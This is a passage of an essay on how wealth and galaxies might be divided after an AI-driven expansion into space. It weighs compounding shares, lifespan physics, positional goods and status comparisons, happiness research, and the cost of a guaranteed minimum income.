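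Tom's case differs from that of the poorer residents in the growing town, whose share fell while their holdings rose. When the total is fixed, one person's share can rise only if somebody else's holding falls. Growth with the cube of time only postpones that fall. If someone's share of a region expanding at light speed shrinks by 1 percent a year, their holding is proportional to t³ × e^(−0.01t), which peaks after 300 years. By year 1,000 it has fallen to about 3 percent of the peak. An owner who never sells avoids this decline, because they keep their stars even if their share becomes tiny.

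Distance would also break up the market. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many messages a settled galaxy could exchange with the one its settlers came from before the expansion of space cut them off. For a civilization expanding at speed v, as a fraction of light speed, the part of its final volume that can exchange at least n messages in turn is

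1 / (1 + vn)³.

If settlers travel at nearly the speed of light, seven-eighths of the galaxies they settle could never send a message home. Only one in 27, or about 740 million of the 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe, could report its settlement and receive a reply. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70 messages with the Milky Way in all of future time.

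People on Earth could still trade titles to distant galaxies before the ships left, but nobody here could manage most of those galaxies or collect anything from them. Patient buyers of property in distant regions would have to live there, and ownership might become concentrated separately in each region. Gravity holds the Local Group together, so the expansion of space doesn't limit trade within it.

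### Growing ratios and growing holdings

Everyone can gain even as their shares diverge, as long as holdings keep growing. The divergence looks mild under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being. Someone whose wealth grows at 4 percent a year doubles it every 17 years, and someone whose wealth grows at 5 percent doubles it every 14. The person with slower growth therefore always has four-fifths as many doublings, and by this measure four-fifths of the gain in well-being, even when the other person holds a million times as much.

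Compounding doesn't undermine the claim of a Pareto improvement on the present, as long as everyone has something to invest and doesn't sell it all. It is an objection only if relative shares matter, either in themselves or because of what a larger share lets its owner do. *Dos Capital* reports that Patel finds inequality on this scale hard to justify, even if everyone else could live on $10 million a year while the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page owned galaxies. Mowshowitz replies that he would gladly take a thousand times his present wealth and an end to aging, whatever other people owned, as long as the political system was stable enough for him to enjoy them in peace.

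## What a larger share would still buy

Mowshowitz doesn't mind other people owning galaxies because he expects extra resources to stop mattering once he is rich enough. That is reasonable for most of what people buy today. A tenth house adds less to its owner's life than the first. Extra wealth may also stop improving health, because a cure costs little to copy once somebody has found it. With superintelligent doctors, a person with $10 million might be as healthy as one with $10 trillion. The critic of *AI 2040* largely agrees about luxuries, but points out that people in rich countries still die for lack of housing or existing treatments, and expects a milder version of this to continue.

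But the premise holds only if returns diminish in every use of resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes how people who get richer first satisfy the wants that fade quickly, then spend on those that fade slowly or not at all. Someone with even one want that never fades will still have a use for their billionth galaxy. The wish to go on living might be such a want.

### How energy becomes years

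The critic's argument about length of life starts from the fact that energy can become useless without disappearing. A hot stove in a cold room can drive an engine, but the engine stops once the stove and the room reach the same temperature, even though all the energy is still there. Physicists call a system's remaining capacity to absorb disorder its negentropy. Thinking uses up negentropy because a mind with limited memory has to correct errors and overwrite old information, and erasing one bit of information creates at least one bit of disorder elsewhere.

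According to Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, at any time and whatever the temperature of the surrounding universe. They were responding to a suggestion that aliens might be lying dormant until space gets colder, when the same energy could supposedly support 10³⁰ times as much computing. They found that waiting gives a civilization no advantage until it has taken over and exhausted all the matter it can reach. At this fixed rate, a thousand times the negentropy allows a thousand times as many erasures, and so about a thousand times as much thinking.

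The supply is finite however carefully people use it. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman argue that no civilization can collect unlimited energy in an expanding universe or think forever on a limited amount. But they calculate that beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle last for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

They estimate that a human body uses about 200 watts. The Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts and will shine for about 10 billion years in all, so all that light, if stored, would power one body for 2 × 10³⁴ years. A galaxy of 100 billion such stars would power it for 2 × 10⁴⁵ years, and a thousand such galaxies for 2 × 10⁴⁸.

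Matter might not last that long. Bennett and colleagues give 10²⁹ years as the experimental lower limit on the proton's lifetime. If protons decay long before anyone's energy runs out, the owner of one galaxy and the owner of a thousand could die at about the same time. The richer owner could still use a faster or larger mind to do a thousand times as much thinking in that time.

### Why location matters

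Distance also limits how much energy a single life can use, since the expansion of space will eventually put every star outside the Local Group out of reach. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, imagines a civilization that surrounds distant stars with collectors and uses the stars' energy to move them home. If the stars and ships could travel at up to a tenth of the speed of light, the civilization could gather stars from up to about 160 million light-years away. In 30 billion years, it would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise.

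At average density, a region of that size contains fewer than 20,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Some methods might do better. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) gives a theoretical limit of one sixty-fourth of the energy now within the cosmic horizon. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) proposes leaving the stars where they are and moving to a rich cluster of galaxies, such as Virgo or Coma, which gravity already holds together.

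The Virgo Cluster has more than a thousand galaxies, so someone who owned a thousand of them could pool their energy for one enormously long life. But if the thousand were scattered at random across the reachable universe, each would be about 1.5 billion light-years from its nearest neighbor, and most of their energy could never reach the owner. The owner could send a copy of themselves to each galaxy, but that would produce a thousand long lives instead of one life a thousand times longer. Whether the extra lives would benefit the owner depends on whether a copy of someone is the same person.

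For the same reason, the richest few, with the equivalent of 5 million Milky Ways each, couldn't use Hooper's method to live 5 million times as long as someone with one Milky Way. But they could trade distant galaxies for nearby ones and outbid poorer people for the places where energy is easiest to pool.

### Are more years worth proportionally more?

The critic says only that years of life don't obviously have diminishing value, and the case depends heavily on whether they do. The table compares a life that uses up one galaxy with one that uses up a thousand, with an ordinary 80-year life as the starting point.

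| How value grows with length of life | Value of the one-galaxy life, as a part of the other |
|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same | 94% |
| A hundred times as long is worth ten times as much | 3% |
| Twice as long is worth twice as much | 0.1% |

One reason to expect diminishing value is that a very long life might become repetitive. Nothing in physics forces a person to repeat themselves, although they might still run out of things worth doing. Krauss and Starkman point out that a finite supply of information allows only a finite number of different computations, but that number is so large that energy would run out first. At the present temperature of space, all the light from a galaxy's stars could power about 5 × 10⁷⁷ erasures. A memory of 260 bits, far too small to hold this paragraph, has more possible states than that. With the light from a thousand galaxies, the memory would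 need only ten more bits for its states to outnumber the erasures.

Forgetting is a more serious problem. A person whose memory can hold a thousand years will have forgotten 99.9 percent of their past by the age of a million. If people value survival because it keeps them connected to their earlier selves, the later years may matter less to the person deciding today. A bigger memory would help, but it would use some of the extra resources.

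Many people also care less about the distant future. Someone who discounts each later year by 1 percent cares about hardly anything after the first thousand years, so a tiny fraction of a star would satisfy them. But a reader who replied to Mowshowitz argues that this indifference wouldn't last. Living for 100 billion years or 10 trillion sounds like forever now, but people watching their families die at the end of the shorter period would feel cheated if others had taken the energy that could have saved them.

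It is hard to say whether to go by a person's judgment when they accept the division or their judgment at the end, 100 billion years later. An agreement made today would rest on the first, and nobody knows how someone would feel after that long.

The factor of a thousand also overstates what equality would achieve, because it compares a poorer person with a richer one. Equal division would give everyone about 2.5 galaxies, so someone who owns one galaxy would live two and a half times as long. The average adult in UBS's lowest group would gain much more, because equal division would multiply their holding by 68, and potentially their lifespan by the same factor.

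### When every galaxy counts the same

Other uses of resources don't depend on how long the owner lives. Total utilitarians believe the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, and that creating happy people adds to the sum. They would therefore value a second galaxy full of flourishing societies as much as the first. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) calculates that, on a view like this, an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value that was possible.

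Linear values needn't be generous. Some people might want as many copies of themselves as possible, or more and more shrines to themselves, even if nobody visited them. Artists might want to rearrange whole galaxies.

As calculated earlier, expansion to the whole reachable universe would bring an adult in UBS's lowest group 95 percent of the possible gain without redistribution, assuming logarithmic utility. If the same person's utility is linear, growth alone brings only 1.5 percent of the possible gain, and a larger expansion doesn't raise that percentage.

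Few people seem to have such values today, and they face a well-known objection. Suppose a government could either guarantee a wonderful society confined to the solar system or take a 0.001 percent chance of filling 10²² stars with equally good ones, with extinction if the gamble failed. A total utilitarian who counted stars would consider the gamble 10¹⁷ times better. Most people would find that fanatical, which is a reason to think that value levels off somewhere.

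Forethought replies that leveling off may make little practical difference. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilizations, then everything humanity could do would change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, even a curve that eventually flattens is almost straight. The value of human expansion levels off only if the limit applies to humanity's own contribution, and Forethought thinks the views that place the limit there have serious problems of their own. Even if this argument is right about which outcomes are best, it doesn't show that many people will want them.

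Trade could greatly reduce how much each side loses from the disagreement. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, people with ordinary tastes get the Milky Way, total utilitarians get all the other galaxies, and both sides end up with nearly everything they want. Giving each person an equal number of galaxies would leave the total utilitarians, the smaller group, much worse off and give the others galaxies they had little use for. But the trade works only because a single galaxy can satisfy one side. If two groups both have linear values and want completely different things, one group can hardly gain a galaxy without the other losing one.

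### A universe put to poor use

The reader who replied to Mowshowitz also imagined twenty people owning 99 percent of the universe and using it in ways that do little for anyone else. Civilization outside their estates would then reach only a hundredth of its possible size, and its members would live only a hundredth as long as they could have.

People whose lives end early have a personal complaint, because they can say that a different division would have been better for them. But a smaller civilization need not be worse for anyone who exists. The people who might have filled the empty galaxies were never born, so, as Forethought observes, they can't complain. Someone who still thinks the universe has been wasted is making an impersonal complaint about how good the universe is as a whole.

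Suppose the twenty owners filled their galaxies with happy, free societies. A total utilitarian might approve, but the people with small shares would still have shorter lives than an equal division would have given them. If everyone had an equal share and used it to build monuments to themselves, nobody could complain of getting less than anyone else, but almost all the galaxies would hold only monuments.

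People who judge impartially would also disagree about what counts as waste. Forethought notes that some environmentalists might want most of the cosmos left as a permanent nature reserve, and that people who care most about preventing suffering might consider any widespread settlement a catastrophe. Both groups might prefer owners who did nothing with their galaxies.

Present evidence is weak that very rich owners would become generous once they had satisfied their own wants. Forethought puts the world's billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at an assumed return of 5 percent. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return, though they could give much more without touching their capital.

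Spreading ownership would make the result more predictable, but it wouldn't necessarily produce better uses on average either. Suppose 1 percent of people would use their galaxies well. If eight billion people owned equal shares, about 1 percent of the universe would be used well. If twenty people drawn at random owned everything, there would be an 82 percent chance that none of them would use it well, but the average over many such draws would still be 1 percent.

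It does more good if owners can cooperate. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models people who want three things: ordinary comforts, copies of themselves, and a shared good that everyone values slightly, such as new societies of happy people. The value of comforts diminishes, while the other two are linear. Each person values a dollar spent on their own copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. With $100 trillion to spend, the model gives these results:

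| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Equal owners who act alone spend nothing on the shared good because each would rather have copies. If they all agree to contribute, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion of spending on something they value, which makes the agreement worthwhile. With only twenty owners, each dollar would bring $20, which is too little. In this model, the agreement is worthwhile only if more than 5 billion people take part.

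It is difficult to get people to contribute to a shared good, since each person gains most if only the others contribute. Someone might even alter their own mind to stop caring about the good, to avoid being asked to contribute. Forethought therefore favors taxation until someone finds a voluntary method that works. But taxation is harder when people control separate galaxies, a problem Forethought also raises in its work on enforcing law in space.

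If people want only a limited amount for themselves, equality can leave less for the common project. Suppose each owner wants one galaxy for private use and would give any others to the project. If 20 people owned all 20 billion galaxies, they would keep 20 and contribute the rest. If 8 billion people owned equal shares, they would keep 8 billion and contribute 12 billion.

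## Relative standing and positional goods

A larger share could buy longer lives and fuller galaxies even if people never compared themselves with others. But people do compare, and someone who becomes a thousand times richer while their acquaintances become a million times richer might feel poorer than before. If that feeling counts toward well-being, it casts doubt on the argument's second step, that well-being depends mainly on absolute holdings, and on the claim that everyone gains.

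### Beaches, titles and diplomas

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He contrasted products that factories can keep making with things that are scarce by nature or social convention, or that crowding spoils. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of growth could satisfy people's desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership. As these desires became more important, extra output would do less to give people what they wanted.

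Some positional goods are scarce objects. Suppose a beach near the hypothetical town has room for five houses, and five of the ten richest residents own them. If every holding grows a thousandfold, the price of a beach house can grow a thousandfold too, and the same five people will still live there. An equal division would let the other residents bid on equal terms, but there would still be only five houses for 100 people. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander expects anything people can't make more of in the future, such as land on Earth and authentic old artifacts, to rise greatly in value.

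The blog post *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) argues that Hirsch was needlessly gloomy about positional goods, which in the America of his time included vacation homes in the Hamptons and places at Harvard. Abundance can at least provide substitutes. Robots could build an orbital beach with the same sand, waves and weather as one on Earth, which would suit people who like swimming but not someone who wanted the beach where their parents met.

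No other good can substitute for rank. If a town's residents line up in order of wealth, one is first and one is last, whether they own thousands or billions. Anyone who moves up the line pushes somebody else down. The same is true of offices such as mayor, unless the town creates more of them, which makes each worth less.

Education is positional in a different way, because people want it partly for what it helps them win. In *More on Positional Goods* (2004), the philosopher Harry Brighouse summarizes a paper he wrote with Adam Swift, later published as *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). They define positional goods as those whose absolute value to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and employers pick the best educated. If every applicant studies for two more years, the same ten people get the jobs. An applicant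 who didn't do the extra study would have a worse chance than before, despite knowing just as much.

Full automation could end this contest by ending the jobs, so people could study whatever they enjoyed. Other contests would survive. In a lawsuit against a neighbor, for example, having a good AI lawyer matters less than having a better one than your neighbor has. If both lawyers become a thousand times more capable, neither of you has a better chance of winning.

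### When a richer person is worse off

A simple formula shows how much people would have to care about status before it could spoil a Pareto improvement. Let c be a person's holding, and let

well-being = log c + β log(c / average c),

with logarithms in base 10. The average is taken over whoever the person compares themselves with, and β is the weight they give to the comparison. If β is 0, this is the logarithmic utility that Drexler assumes. Someone with β above 1 would rather earn $50,000 where others earn $25,000 than earn $100,000 where everyone else earns the same.

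If all holdings grow by the same factor, nobody's relative position changes, and everyone gains. Thousandfold growth adds 3 to each person's well-being, whatever their β. Drexler gives this reply to worries about status in his *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, although he claims only that growth reduces the problem "to some degree".

If one person's holding grows a thousandfold while the average grows a millionfold, the first part of the formula still adds 3, but the ratio of their holding to the average falls to a thousandth of what it was, which subtracts 3β. The total change is 3 − 3β, so the person is worse off if β is above 1. With a β of 2, the total is −3, which is as bad as losing nine-tenths of their money while everyone else's stays the same.

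In general, if a person's holding grows by a factor of G and the average grows by a larger factor A, the person loses when β is greater than

log G / (log A − log G).

| Growth of the person's holding | Growth of the average | The person loses if β is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | No value of β |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | 0.33 |

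Gaps that open slowly through compounding do less damage than the table might suggest. If someone's holding grows at 4 percent a year and the average grows at 5 percent, the long-run threshold is 4. It would fall to 1 only if the average grew twice as fast as the holding.

Status matters most when somebody's holding doesn't grow at all. If one rich resident of the town captures all the new wealth from space, the average rises a thousandfold and each of the other 99 loses 3β. This is a Pareto improvement if people care only about absolute holdings, but not if any of the 99 cares even slightly about status. The result assumes that they compare themselves with the average. If they instead compared themselves with the typical resident, whose wealth hasn't changed, they would lose no status.

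Under the formula, the rich can also have a complaint against equality. If the town grows a thousandfold and then divides everything equally, each of the ten richest has 118 times as much as before, which adds 2.07. But they fall from 8.5 times the average to the average, which subtracts 0.93β, so they are worse off if β is above 2.2. The more people care about status, the harder it is to make everyone better off without keeping the existing proportions. This supports honoring existing claims, although it would protect any existing ranking and doesn't show that people deserve their ranks.

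### How much people mind

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked respondents to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, you earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others.

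Under the formula, that choice implies a β above 0.5. It doesn't show that anyone's β is above 1, which would require a choice with a smaller difference in rank. The scenario was also hypothetical, and people may have found it hard to believe that prices would stay the same if everyone around them earned $200,000.

The answers varied greatly between goods. Hanson's digest of this research, *Mea Culpa*, reports that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the 1998 survey, and vacation time was the least. In a later survey by the same researchers, health and safety were among the least positional. This suggests that someone who objects to dying earlier than a person with more galaxies mainly wants to live longer, and would want to even if nobody else lived longer. By contrast, technology might make everyone as attractive as today's film stars, but half of them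 would still be less attractive than the median.

Surveys of how people feel don't rely on hypothetical choices. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) matched Americans' reports of their well-being with average earnings in their area, following the same people over several years and controlling for their own income. When their neighbors earned more, people tended to be less happy, by about as much as if their own income had fallen by the same amount. The effect was stronger among people who socialized more with their neighbors.

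Taken literally, this means that a raise for everyone would make nobody happier, which would require an enormous β. That is probably too strong, because one year's reported income is a noisy measure of how well off someone is, and the noise makes a person's own income seem less important than it is.

The effect also depends on which neighbors are counted. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) uses Gallup survey data and finds that people tend to be better off in a richer ZIP code but worse off in a richer metropolitan area. Rich people on your street may help pay for a good park, while rich people across the city drive up the price of housing, so some of what looks like concern about status may be concern about rent.

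Norway had long made its citizens' tax records public, but looking someone up took effort until 2001, when newspapers put the records online and anyone could search for a colleague's income. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that after the records went online, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent.

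The website changed what people knew but not what they earned, so rents and parks can't easily explain why the happiness gap between rich and poor widened. If the change worked only by making comparison easier, β must have been at least 0.29 afterward, and higher if Norwegians were already comparing themselves with others. But the gap could have widened because the rich felt better, because the poor felt worse, or both, so we can't tell from this result whether Norwegians became less happy overall.

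### Whether growth makes countries happier

We can also estimate β from whole countries. Under the formula, if one Norwegian has ten times as much as another, their well-being differs by 1 + β. If all Norwegians become ten times richer together, each gains only 1. With a β of 1, national growth would therefore raise happiness half as much as a comparison of rich and poor people at a single moment would predict, and with a very large β, it would bring almost none of the predicted gain.

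The economist Richard Easterlin reported something close to this last result, now known as the Easterlin paradox, in 1974. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) reviews more than fifty years of debate about it. At any given time, people in richer countries are happier on average, but O'Connor reports no meaningful correlation between a country's long-run economic growth and the long-run growth of its happiness, though he acknowledges that this remains controversial. An analysis described by the Economics Observatory also finds no significant correlation between the two kinds of growth in high-income countries, but in poor countries higher national income does go with greater happiness.

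Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reached the opposite conclusion in 2008. They found that happiness tends to rise as countries get richer, and that the happiness gap between rich and poor countries is about as large as the relationship between income and happiness within a country would predict. If people compare themselves mainly with their compatriots, these findings would put β close to zero.

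Even if happiness doesn't rise with growth, the reason might be that people get used to having more, not that they care about status. In the formula, a person with a high β can end up worse off because others got richer, while a person who only gets used to money ends up where they started. Habituation would weaken the case for equal division as much as the case for abundance, because the town's poorer residents would also get used to having $60 million instead of $10 million.

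Some of the best evidence on how happiness varies with income comes from the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults about how they felt at that moment. Both their momentary feelings and their satisfaction with life rose steadily with the logarithm of income, with no sign of the plateau at $75,000 that influential earlier research had suggested.

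This supports the logarithmic curve that Drexler assumes, but it can't show that people care about absolute wealth. Americans who earn more than others also rank above them, so comparing rich and poor at one time measures 1 + β but can't isolate β. The same data would fit whether money bought comfort or mostly the knowledge of being ahead.

Killingsworth later compared 33,269 working Americans with two much wealthier groups, of 49 and 2,129 people, in *Money and Happiness* (2024). Life satisfaction averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale among people with low incomes and nearly 6 among the wealthy, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*. Killingsworth cautions that the study doesn't prove money causes the difference.

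Research within the richest group gives a weaker result. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues surveyed two groups totaling more than 4,000 millionaires for *The Happiness of Millionaires* and found that the wealthier ones were modestly happier, and only above about $8 million in one group and $10 million in the other. Millionaires who had earned their money were moderately happier than those who had inherited it. After full automation, almost nobody could earn a fortune by working, so claims on space might bring their owners less happiness than earned wealth, as inherited wealth seems to.

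### From millionaires to galaxies

None of this evidence covers amounts of wealth close to those that an expansion into space would involve. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousandfold difference in wealth accounts for two points on the seven-point scale. At the same rate, expanding from today's energy supply to the Sun's whole output would add almost nine points, but wealthy people are already only about one point below the top of the scale.

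So either the line must bend or people must change what they mean by a score of seven. If it bends because people have satisfied their ordinary wants, comparison with others could account for a growing share of the benefit they still get from money. In the formula, β would rise with wealth, roughly as Hirsch predicted. A survey of people earning $50,000 would then understate how much galaxy owners care about rank.

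But low rank might hurt much less if abundance gave everyone a good home and superintelligent doctors. Low rank today often comes with bad housing, insecure work and worse medical care, and surveys can't fully separate these from the experience of ranking low. People might also be able to alter their own minds to care less, or more, about status.

The evidence on neighbors is another reason to doubt the extrapolation, because people seem to compare themselves with those they know about and meet. Someone who owns a thousand galaxies on the far side of the reachable universe would be too far away to be a neighbor. Whether people will mind vast inequality may therefore depend as much on how far apart they live as on how much they own.

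### Living among equals

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander reaches the hopeful conclusion that people in a settled galaxy might rarely meet anyone much richer or poorer than themselves. He points out that the galaxy has some 400 billion stars and the Earth only about 3,000 billionaires. The richest might all move to one luxurious gated world, while people living on a universal income settled on worlds of their own. By the year 10,000, the average person might never have met anyone with a different level of wealth. In another version, each plutocrat rules a world as an immortal god-king and competes for subjects by offering better living conditions. The subjects would mostly deal with neighbors as rich as themselves.

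Under the formula, poorer residents would gain a surprising amount by living apart from richer ones. After the town has grown a thousandfold in proportion, a poorer resident's $10 million is a sixth of the $60 million average, and the formula subtracts 0.78β for this gap. If the ninety poorer residents founded their own town, the average there would be $10 million, and this loss would disappear. An equal division would instead give each of them a gain of 0.78 + 0.78β. For someone with a β of 1, living among equals therefore provides half the benefit of an equal division, with no transfer of wealth.

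The ten richest would each lose 0.93β because they would no longer have anyone to look down on. They might pay poorer people to stay, and the god-kings' competition for subjects could consist of such payments. A poor person who cared little about status could then do well by living near a plutocrat who cared a lot about it.

People would still have to avoid knowing about each other, though. The Norwegians whose happiness changed after 2001 had only gained access to a website; they hadn't moved or acquired new neighbors. People on a world connected to the rest of the galaxy by radio would hear about the gated one, even if the news arrived thousands of years late, and some of them might think about little else.

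Separating people by wealth could be painful for families. If the widest gap opens between generations, as Alexander suggests, living only among financial equals would put grandparents and grandchildren on different worlds. Each community would also have to keep dividing as its members' savings diverged.

Virtual worlds would avoid some of these problems. Alexander imagines poor people sharing a simulation in which everyone is equal, while the rich are stuck in another with nothing to do except praise each other's wealth. A person could even live in a simulation as its richest inhabitant. This would satisfy someone who wanted to feel superior, but most people who want status want real respect, which programs that only acted impressed wouldn't provide. Simulated admirers with experiences of their own would provide it, but they would have low status themselves.

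### More than one ladder

People can also compete over different things. Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a society could avoid large differences in self-esteem if its members disagreed about what was worth being good at. In a town of 100 people, every resident could be best at something if there were 100 contests, in gardening, chess, singing and so on, instead of only one.

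Nozick also thought that equalizing one thing would lead people to compare themselves on another. If the town divided its wealth equally, its residents might care more about looks or athletic talent. Equalizing wealth would then remove one source of low status but make others more painful. By the same reasoning, the loss of wages might make wealth matter less to people's opinion of themselves, especially if nobody could hope to change their rank in wealth.

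The No Set Gauge essay is much less hopeful about that last possibility. In a passage Alexander quotes, it predicts that people without much capital will have only local social games to play, because AIs will be better at everything else, including poetry and philosophy. It also predicts that anyone important will owe their position to something they or a relative did before AI took over. This seems too pessimistic about the games themselves, since people still admire human chess champions long after computers began to beat them. But the essay may be right that newcomers will be shut out of some status hierarchies, and a low rank is harder to bear if it is permanent.

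The contests might also be less separate than they look. A rich gardener could afford a private planet with ideal soil, and a rich singer could buy a better voice. Unless the rules limited what competitors could spend, wealth would help people win almost every other contest. People also rank the contests themselves, so the best player in an obscure card game may not get much admiration outside it.

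### Whether envy should count

The economist John Harsanyi would reject much of the complaint without measuring it. He was a utilitarian who thought morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded preferences he called antisocial, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian concern for others rests on goodwill, which doesn't require helping someone with their ill will toward a third person. On this view, if a man is miserable only because his sister is happy, that is no reason to make her less happy.

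Excluding envy sets β to zero in the moral calculation, so a person whose holding grew a thousandfold has gained 3. Consistency also requires excluding the pleasure of being superior. The ten richest residents could then no longer object that an equal division took away their rank. They could complain only that they could have been even richer.

Harsanyi's exclusion seems right for pure envy, which would be satisfied if the richer person's wealth were destroyed. But many people who fall behind have a different complaint. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank argues that some positional spending imposes "large and tangible economic costs" on people who can't easily avoid them. For example, when richer parents bid up the price of housing near good schools, other parents must pay more or send their children to a worse school, even if they are happy for the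 richer family. Frank would charge people for such spending, much as governments charge factories for pollution.

Adam Smith described a related harm in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that the ancient Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a laborer in the Europe of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Amartya Sen later used the example to argue that having less income than others can leave someone unable, in absolute terms, to do something important, such as take part in the life of their community. Faster thinking might be a future example. If most people paid to think a thousand times faster, someone who couldn't afford it might be unable to follow a conversation, even if they owned what would be a fortune today, and could end up alone even if they envied no one.

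Such cases matter even to philosophers who don't value equality for its own sake. *Priority and Position* sets out the argument that anyone who cares about people's absolute well-being has a reason to equalize shares of positional goods, because having less of them than others makes what you have less useful. Devon Cass discusses this argument as a challenge to people who want only to give priority to the badly off, or to make sure everyone has enough. We can say how much of an ordinary good such as food is enough without knowing what other people have, but whether someone's AI lawyer or faster mind is good enough depends on what others have.

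This supports equalizing particular goods more than it supports equalizing everything. A court could give both sides in a lawsuit equally capable AI lawyers without redistributing their galaxies, and a school could admit pupils by lottery. Such measures work less well the more easily rich people can avoid them, for instance by settling disputes outside the courts.

Harsanyi's view also does little to support Drexler's prediction that abundance will reduce conflict. People who resent their neighbors' wealth may fight over it whether or not their resentment should count morally. A party that cares enough about status might even prefer a smaller total in which it ranked higher, since a thousandfold expansion shared in existing proportions would leave its rank unchanged.

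## A guaranteed minimum and how it differs from equality

Someone who doesn't mind ranking last still needs enough to live on, and honoring existing claims doesn't provide that for everyone. People who own nothing gain nothing from proportional growth, so somebody has to transfer resources to them. A guaranteed minimum is a standing commitment to transfer enough that nobody falls below a set level of resources, however much others hold.

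A guaranteed minimum can end poverty while leaving inequality almost unchanged. In the hypothetical town, the 101st resident, who owned nothing, could have $10 million after the thousandfold growth if each of the ten richest gave up $1 million. The richest would keep $509 million each, and the town's Gini coefficient would still be 0.75.

A single gift of $10 million wouldn't guarantee a minimum, because the recipient could gamble it away. To keep everyone above the minimum, the town would have to pay again whenever somebody lost everything, pay an income that recipients couldn't sell in advance, or forbid people from selling the last part of what they own.

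### What a minimum would cost

Bostrom and colleagues argue for universal benefit as compensation for risk, but they also have a separate argument, based on how small a share of resources generosity would come to require. They call their proposal "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Some wants and ideals, such as basic incomes and help for animals, need only limited resources, and hardly anyone opposes them except because of the resources they would use. A vast economy could satisfy all of these with a minute fraction of its total resources.

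Bostrom and colleagues' main illustration is an income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth, plus futuristic health care and entertainment, paid for with 5 percent of world output. The income alone would require a world economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, depending on how one compares prices between countries. Reaching that size would take about six doublings, or some 210 years if output doubled roughly every 35 years, as output per person did over the past century. Bostrom and colleagues cite Hanson's estimate that after human-level machine intelligence the economy might double every year or even every month.

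The cost depends heavily on how far the expansion has gone. The table assumes 7.6 billion people and a 2017 economy of $81 trillion at market exchange rates.

| Size of the world economy, compared with 2017 | Cost of $40,000 a year for everyone, as a part of output |
|---|---|
| The same | 375% |
| 10 times | 38% |
| 75 times | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.4% |
| 1 million times | 0.0004% |

A reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, suggests that 0.00001 percent of output might be enough to fund a guaranteed minimum. That would require an economy nearly 40 million times as large as in 2017. Growth on that scale could happen if people used much of the Sun's energy, but it wouldn't help anyone who lost their wages in the first years of automation. After tenfold growth, the same guarantee would take more than a third of world output, so it would still be expensive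 and contentious.

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1 percent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Raising that share to 10 percent might not matter very much, but giving nothing would be a disaster. They therefore recommend minimizing the chance of giving nothing, instead of maximizing the average amount given.

One way to do this is to let many people with different values shape the future. Suppose 20 owners control everything, and each has an 80 percent chance of giving nothing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 give nothing is only about 1 percent. If they are all swayed by the same fashion or the same AI adviser, it could be as high as 80 percent. The other way is to ensure that anyone who gains overwhelming power is at least slightly generous.

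The number of recipients also has to be limited. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly, which would make today's system of child support unsustainable. After a thousandfold expansion, the $40,000 guarantee takes 0.4 percent of output, but if the population then doubled eight times while output stayed the same, it would take nearly all of it. They suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough to support it. The state could also allow some unfunded children, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy.

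### Rights and gifts

People could receive a minimum as a legal right or as a gift. The citizens' dividend in *AI 2040* is a legal right, while Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* relies on gifts. Alexander thinks rule by a few oligarchs is unlikely, calling it a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for all, and he doesn't recommend it. But he offers Amodei's promise to give away a tenth of his wealth as a reason not to fear it.

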